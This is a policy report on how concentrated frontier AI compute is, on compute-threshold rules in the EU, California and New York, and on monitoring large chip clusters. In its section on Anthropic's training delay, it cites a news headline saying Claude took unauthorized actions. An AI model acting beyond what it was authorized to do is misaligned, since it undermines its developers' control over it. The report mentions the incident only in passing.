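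For the end of 2023, the published figures cover only OpenAI, which had 103,000 H100-equivalents, but it is still possible to estimate an upper limit for the effective number. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and a reported $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024. If its spending grew smoothly, it was spending about $0.9 billion a year when 2023 ended, enough to rent about 35,000 H100s at the 2023 price of about $3 an hour each. xAI was months old, and its Colossus 1 site did not open until September 2024. For the upper limit, xAI is assumed to have already had 20,000 H100s, the number it later rented from Oracle to train Grok-2.

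With those three fleets, the effective number could have been at most about 4, and only if Google DeepMind and Meta each had about 77,000 H100-equivalents. This limit is rough because the two Anthropic spending figures come from different sources and may not cover the same costs. But it suggests that the five developers became more equal during 2024, when xAI built Colossus and Anthropic's budget grew. Anthropic's fleet rose from about a third of OpenAI's at the end of 2023 to 54% in 2024 and 68% in 2025.

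The gap between the largest and smallest of the five widened in 2025, from twofold to almost threefold, but all five were still well within a factor of ten of one another. SpaceXAI had about 35% of OpenAI's capacity. If OpenAI's fleet grew fourfold a year and SpaceXAI's only threefold, it would take more than four years for SpaceXAI to fall below a tenth of OpenAI's capacity.

The group is fixed at five developers, so its effective number can't exceed five. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the data so far cover only the largest US developers, mainly because Epoch AI knows that part of the industry best. Adding Chinese and smaller developers would raise the effective number only slightly. If five more developers had 100,000 H100-equivalents each, it would be 5.2.

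Training runs were much less equal in size than fleets. The formula gives an effective number of only 2.5 for the five developers' largest estimated runs in mid-2025, because Grok-3 was so much larger than the others. xAI had the smallest fleet of the five, so its lead came from how it used its chips. The frontier can therefore look concentrated when measured by largest run, even if several developers have similar resources.

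### The leaders' growing share of AI compute

The best record of growth comes from OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity in electrical power. Its capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI rounded these figures, and rounding affects the first one most. If the true figure for 2023 was between 0.15 and 0.25 GW, capacity grew between 2.7-fold and 3.6-fold a year.

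Computing capacity grew faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, or 17-fold over the two years. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

The other leaders' fleets also grew faster than the world total, except SpaceXAI's, which grew at about the same rate. The five fleets combined grew 4.2-fold in 2025. Their share of all AI chips sold rose from 22% to 31%, with the total reaching about 20 million H100-equivalents. The increase in share is likely but not certain. If Google DeepMind's fleet was at the top of its interval in 2024 and at the bottom in 2025, the share would have risen only from 27% to 28%.

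The five developers had a higher share of the chips in use. Only 12–16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five had between 38% and 51% of that capacity. Josh You of Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that their share was probably under half. He did not try to break down the rest, but thought it was likely used by smaller developers of language models, by companies that run open-weight models, and for AI in images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

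#### How quickly the share could grow

You illustrated what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic kept outgrowing everyone else. Suppose the two have 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, and the time it takes to double is:

ln(2) / ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

You rounds this to two and a half years. After almost five years, the share would have doubled twice, to 80%. The result is sensitive to both growth rates, because what matters is the ratio between them:

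| Leaders' growth per year | World growth per year | Years from 20% to 40% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5x | 3x | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 4x | 3x | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4x | 2.6x | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5x | 3x | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The last row is close to what happened in 2025, when the combined fleet of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about fivefold. The row above it uses a more recent figure for world growth, from Epoch AI's finding in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Both rows suggest that growth in You's illustration may be too slow for the near term, but neither pace could continue for long.

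The limit is the supply of new chips. Once the leaders use most of the world's AI compute, their fleets can't grow much faster than the total. You calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even as computing gets cheaper. Spending would have to rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $4 trillion by 2029. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Without that, the leaders' growth would slow, and followers able to keep their share of the supply would stop falling further behind.

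#### Money and ownership

The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, can use their revenue to buy a larger share of compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The leaders' purchases also make computing more expensive for others. You considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight chip supply in early 2026 and of a roughly 30% rise in rental prices. At $2.60 an hour instead of $2, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $180 million rather than $140 million. A long contract signed before the increase would protect a developer from it, which favors companies that can commit money years ahead. The clearest example is Anthropic, which had $321.4 billion of leases that had yet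 to start.

Ownership of chips has become more concentrated too. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The data do not cover every owner. Epoch AI also left out earlier years because its records for Google's own chips begin in 2023, so the comparison covers less than two years.

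Most of these owners are not among the five leading developers, so the rise means that fewer companies decide who can rent compute, but not that fewer can train models. The owners' combined capital spending is also still growing, from $140.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The five owners did not hold the other 29% of compute at the end of 2025, which came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. If all of those chips were running, they could complete about 200 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 100 days. More developers can pass a fixed threshold even as the largest companies' share grows, because the total triples every year and a smaller share of it is usually still more compute than the year before.

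### Rentals and new developers

SpaceX's decision to rent out its data centres weakens the case that the frontier is concentrating in one way. The company owns one of the largest fleets but chose rental income over keeping all of it for its own models, so rivals could obtain capacity that would have taken years to build.

But most of that capacity went to companies that already had more than SpaceXAI. Colossus 1 has about 276,000 H100-equivalents. If that amount moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and everything else stayed as it was at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's fleet would shrink by almost half and the effective number would fall from 4.5 to 4.3. The actual figure for 2026 will also depend on how fast each company has added chips, including SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 was due to reach around 1.8 million H100-equivalents by early 2027.

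The rental to Reflection AI is better evidence of access for newcomers. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for around 280,000 H100-equivalents. At the same price per H100-equivalent, Reflection's $150 million a month would rent about 46,000, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two months. That would put a start-up near the frontier if GPT-6 Astra's reported compute is right.

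Staying within a factor of ten of the leader would be harder. If the frontier returned to fivefold growth a year, Reflection would need a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year later and one of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP the year after that. The larger run would take about 730,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, more than SpaceXAI had in total at the end of 2025. The $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by April 2025 was less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The money raised by new laboratories is good evidence that more developers can reach 10^26 FLOP, but weaker evidence that more will stay within a factor of ten of the leader.

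Some established developers could also train larger models than they have so far. You notes that little is known about how much compute Microsoft and Amazon give their own AI teams, and that either could already have a large fleet of chips. If either decided to compete at the largest scale, the frontier would become less concentrated without any new chips.

### When the largest run stops growing

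The number of organizations that can train near the largest scale depends on the size of the leader's runs as well as on what followers can afford. If the leader stops making larger runs, more followers become able to train near that scale and the count rises, even if they fall further behind the leader in resources.

Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP and a follower's uses 3 × 10^25, or 3% as much. The leader has 20 times as many chips, and its fleet grows fourfold a year, while the follower's fleet and training runs grow threefold. If the leader uses its new chips for experiments and serving users rather than a larger run, the follower reaches 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the leader's run, after 13 months and enters the frontier count. By then the leader has 27 times as many chips as the follower, up from 20. If the leader's runs had grown fivefold a year, the follower's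 run would be less than 2% as large as the leader's after the same 13 months, and the follower would still be outside the count.

Since July 2025, the record for training compute has only about doubled, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has kept growing three- to fourfold a year. The threshold for being near the frontier therefore rose much more slowly than the leaders' spending, and a developer with 10^26 FLOP of training compute could still qualify in late 2026.

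#### Anthropic's delay

A leading developer can also choose to hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His follow-up essay of November 30 proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

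Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its latest model in November but will now begin in January 2027, or later if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The main aims of the delay are to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei described the decision as a precaution and not a response to an incident.

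Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the delay described in the essay applies to training. These news reports also don't give the model's size, so Nesov's figure of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in backslashN's thread remains a guess.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is a short time for the frontier count, since at fivefold growth a year the record rises by only about 20% in six weeks. If Nesov's figure is right, the delay keeps the cutoff for being near the frontier just under 10^26 FLOP for six more weeks before it rises to 1.5 × 10^26. Only developers whose largest run falls between those two levels would stay in the count because of the delay, and they could drop out sooner if SpaceX, which has been training Grok 5 on Colossus 2, sets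 a higher record first.

The delay also doesn't change Anthropic's share of compute or the effective number, because its chips remain available for research and its contracts for more are unaffected. Moving staff could have a larger effect on its progress. Nolan reports that Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

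The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, modeled how much the delay slows AI development. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later in the model, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. Using the same model, the group estimates a larger effect from another of Anthropic's steps, a trial in which the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. If that rule applied throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Neither estimate directly measures the effect on training compute, which could keep growing during such a wait.

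A single company's pause also has little effect on the frontier if its rivals continue. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training or releases, but that neither was stopping. Kaplan describes a broader proposal from OpenAI, that developers adopt common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If all the leaders stopped at such a limit for a year and smaller developers kept scaling up, more of them would come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The safety policy would then raise the frontier count, even if the leaders still had most of the chips.

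## How laws use fixed thresholds, and what a moving threshold would change

Current laws set fixed thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. The EU and California each chose a threshold about one-fifth of the largest known training run at the time. The EU agreed on its AI Act in December 2023, the month Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5 × 10^25 FLOP), and California enacted its law in September 2025, when the largest known run was Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP). If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, the EU's threshold is now about one-hundredth of the record and California's about one-tenth.

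| Rule | Level (FLOP) | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Enforcement against model providers began on August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
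| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | The Trump administration announced its withdrawal in May 2025 |

The executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government. The Diffusion Framework was a set of export rules issued at the end of the Biden administration. According to Kumar and Manning, it placed requirements on "controlled models" above the same threshold to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI.

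### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models (those that can do many tasks) according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* explains. Training compute is a stand-in for capability. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

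Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that providers are expected to know in advance that they will pass it, because a large training run takes so much planning. A provider can argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". That argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

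A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission's 2025 consultation draft applied this to systemic-risk models if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. That much compute takes about 970 H100s running for 100 days and costs roughly $5 million, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, assumed that no existing modification was that large. The final guidelines of July 2025 instead set the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute, and use a third of 10^25 FLOP only if the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure. The threshold for modifying Llama 3.1-405B is therefore about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 3.3 × 10^24.

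The Commission must change the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't reopen the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold. The official text of late July still has 10^25.

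### California and New York

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so continued pretraining counts. The definition does not mention compute for a larger "teacher" model or for synthetic data.

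A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model, so the law can apply before a training run ends. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model therefore appears to be outside the definition.

Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

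New York uses the same compute level and revenue test, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large frontier developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

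### From models above a threshold to companies under the law

The number of models and companies that the EU regulates differs from the 33 models and twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, partly because of where models are offered. The AI Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A model available only in China is outside its scope. If ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco did not offer their models in the EU, the number of developers would fall from twelve to eight.

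Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, PPC Land reports. This deadline applies to nearly every model on the mid-2025 list that its developer offered in the EU. Kumar and Manning write that it is unclear whether video and image generators count as general-purpose models. The answer affects the number of models more than the number of companies, because OpenAI and Google also have language models above 10^25 FLOP.

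Other differences raise the legal number. Kumar and Manning's forecast covers only released models, while SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally. Their forecast also leaves out companies that modify existing models. Regulators may count each released variant as a separate model.

The revenue test makes no difference for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX, whose revenues are all well above $500 million, but it matters for new laboratories. Reflection AI rents enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If it did such a run after earning less than $500 million in the previous year, it would have only the basic duties and would not have to publish a risk framework or register in New York.

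None of the three governments appears to have published how many developers its law covers. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, but the Commission seems not to have published one by early December 2026. New York's law and the state's announcement do not name any covered company, as Bot Mutiny points out. Registration should give New York an exact count of large frontier developers in January.

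Public evidence currently supports counting two developers above 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI qualifies because of Grok-3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI qualifies if the figure for GPT-6 Astra is right. Google is very likely a third. Chip Dispatch expects Anthropic to register too, but Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, so whether it qualifies depends on its largest models. Including both Anthropic and Meta would bring the total to five, though there are no usable estimates for Meta's recent runs.

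Even when a company is covered, many of its strong models may not be. If Anthropic has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it is a frontier developer, but it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. It could release a Claude model trained with less compute than that, even one that advanced the capability frontier, without having to publish a report.

### How a moving threshold would work

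Kumar and Manning sketch a rule that a regulator could apply for three months at a time. On the first day of each period, the regulator identifies the largest existing model. Developers then have extra reporting or transparency duties for any model they train during that period with at least a tenth as much compute. The threshold stays fixed until the next period, even if someone trains a larger model in the meantime.

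Applied to past models, with Epoch AI's estimates and with release or announcement dates standing in for training dates, the rule would have worked like this:

| Quarter beginning | Largest existing model (FLOP) | Line for the quarter | Models above the line | Models below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Grok-3, GPT-4.5 | |
| April 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Claude Opus 4 | Pangu Ultra |
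| July 2025 | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Grok 4, GPT-5 | |
| January 2026 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | | Kimi K2.5 |
| January 2027 | GPT-6 Astra, reportedly just under 10^27 | Just under 10^26 | | |

Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold. Under the moving rule, it would have had extra duties in March 2025 but not in April. A law would also have to choose the date that decides a model's status. A 100-day run is longer than a quarter, so a developer could start a run above the moving threshold and finish it below.

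### Caseload against absolute risk

The main attraction of a moving threshold is a steady number of cases. For a moving threshold of one order of magnitude, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend. Their median forecast for the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 165 models by the end of 2028. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, so 165 models would mean between four and five per staff member. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

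Under a moving threshold, the regulator's caseload would still grow if developers' duties lasted for as long as they offered each model. It would grow more slowly than under a fixed threshold, because the forecast implies about 60 near-frontier models over 2025–2028, compared with about 140 new models above 10^25 FLOP. The caseload would stay level only if the duties for a model ended once the frontier had moved far enough ahead of it.

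Ending an older model's obligations is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the model can still do everything it could do before. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its compute relative to the frontier. The relative view has some merit in cybersecurity, where defenders may already have used a stronger model to find and fix the weaknesses that an older one could exploit. It is much less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that can give expert-level help with one does not become safer when another company trains a larger model.

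SB 53's findings, as recorded in AGORA, include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which favours a moving threshold. But they also say that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The law defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in one incident.

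A moving threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which developers often keep secret. In late 2026, a regulator that relied on Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would set the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while one that accepted the newspaper figure for GPT-6 Astra would set it at almost 10^26. A law could require confidential reports from domestic developers, but the largest run might be abroad. Developers would also gain from overstating the size of the largest run, because a higher threshold would exempt more of their smaller models.

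Kumar and Manning's rule would keep the caseload steady only on average, because one company's decision can change the duties of all the others. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the number of developers near the frontier fell by about ten. From April, the rule would have let those developers train new models of the same size without extra duties.

A fixed threshold is easier to apply than a moving one because a developer can work out before a run whether it will cross 10^26 FLOP, without knowing its competitors' secrets. But a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of developers, many of them far from the frontier. Epoch AI concludes that any regulation based on compute thresholds must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

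Raising the threshold as the largest training run grows would make it worse at catching capable models that used less compute. Kimi K2.5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with only 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both fixed thresholds and a moving threshold of 5 × 10^25. As algorithms improve, a threshold meant to catch a given level of capability has to fall. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 would need only about 1.6 × 10^23 by December 2026.

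Post-training further weakens the link between compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for the best-performing version of OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, yet improved performance far more per operation than pretraining did. A regulator that adds the compute from both stages can therefore underestimate a reasoning model's capability. Fixed and moving thresholds share this problem because both use that total.

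### Revision, capability tests and rules for companies

Supporters of fixed thresholds can reply that lawmakers need only revise them from time to time. The EU has a procedure for this, and California requires a yearly review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53 so that they apply to models and developers "at the frontier". It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both criteria count against an automatic moving threshold. The department can only recommend a change, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature acts.

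People who want a revision also disagree about its direction, because limiting the number of regulated firms calls for a higher threshold, while accounting for better algorithms calls for a lower one. The Commission would have to raise the EU's threshold to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to return it to a fifth of the largest run. Even 10^26 would exclude ten of the twelve developers on the mid-2025 list, including Mistral, the only one based in the EU. That would meet France's and Germany's concern about local firms, but it would also remove the presumption for most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic has called for a legal threshold of 10^25.

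Capability tests more directly identify models that a compute threshold misses. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP because of what it can do, and the Act's recitals, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, call for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. But someone has to test the model, usually after the developer has trained it, while a compute total is available beforehand. Regulators can therefore use compute to choose which models to test, and use designation to cover capable models trained with less compute.

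OpenAI's proposal for common limits relies partly on pretraining loss, which Kaplan calls an excellent research tool. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss whatever a model gains at that stage.

A third reply is to regulate companies instead of individual models. SB 53 already does this in part, since it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering their frontier models as a group. A law could go further and apply to any firm whose total spending on AI research exceeds some amount. It would cover Anthropic however small its final runs were, and the number of regulated companies would change slowly. But it would miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method, such as Magic, which reported matching a leading open base model for about $500,000, so a spending rule would also need capability tests.

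### What the counts mean for monitoring large clusters

Some proposals for an international agreement to slow AI depend on inspectors monitoring every cluster large enough for a dangerous training run. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that every cluster that could use them would be monitored. In the LessWrong thread on Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN calls the news "really bad" for such proposals because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough for a dangerous run, if they aren't already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A and that a pause could not last as long.

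The number of clusters to watch rises quickly as the dangerous level of compute falls. The table shows the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents divided by the number of chips each run needs at 40% utilization.

| Training compute | Chips for a 100-day run | Most clusters of that size the world's chips could form | Chips for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 59 | 79,000 |
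| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 590 | 7,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 5,900 | 790 |

The real numbers are lower, because many chips are in much larger clusters. But a covert developer could spread a training run over a year, and would then need only about a quarter as many chips. An agreement that monitored only clusters of 29,000 chips or more would miss a one-year run of 10^26 FLOP on 8,000 chips.

More countries would also have to take part. Between two and six countries have enough chips on their territory for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but between 10 and 30 have enough for 10^26. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for around 100 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

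Inspecting only the five leading developers would leave an even larger gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that these developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Monitoring chip owners would cover more with fewer inspections, since five companies owned 71% of the total.

Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that a model as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP to train with the best methods of 2026, and that one as good as Fable 5.2 would take more. If so, monitoring clusters that can reach 10^26 FLOP would still be useful.

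Covert projects also need compute for research, which makes them harder than the table suggests. If final runs take the share of research spending that Denain and Wu found, a covert project would need roughly four to ten times as much compute as its final run. But much of the additional compute goes to experiments to find out which methods work, and those findings would be published under Plan A. Sharing algorithms would therefore remove one of the main obstacles to a covert run.

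A moving threshold would not work as a limit in such an agreement, because each new record would raise it. A fixed limit would weaken each year as algorithms improved. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years. Inspectors would then have to watch clusters a tenth as large, and existing chips could form up to ten times as many of them.
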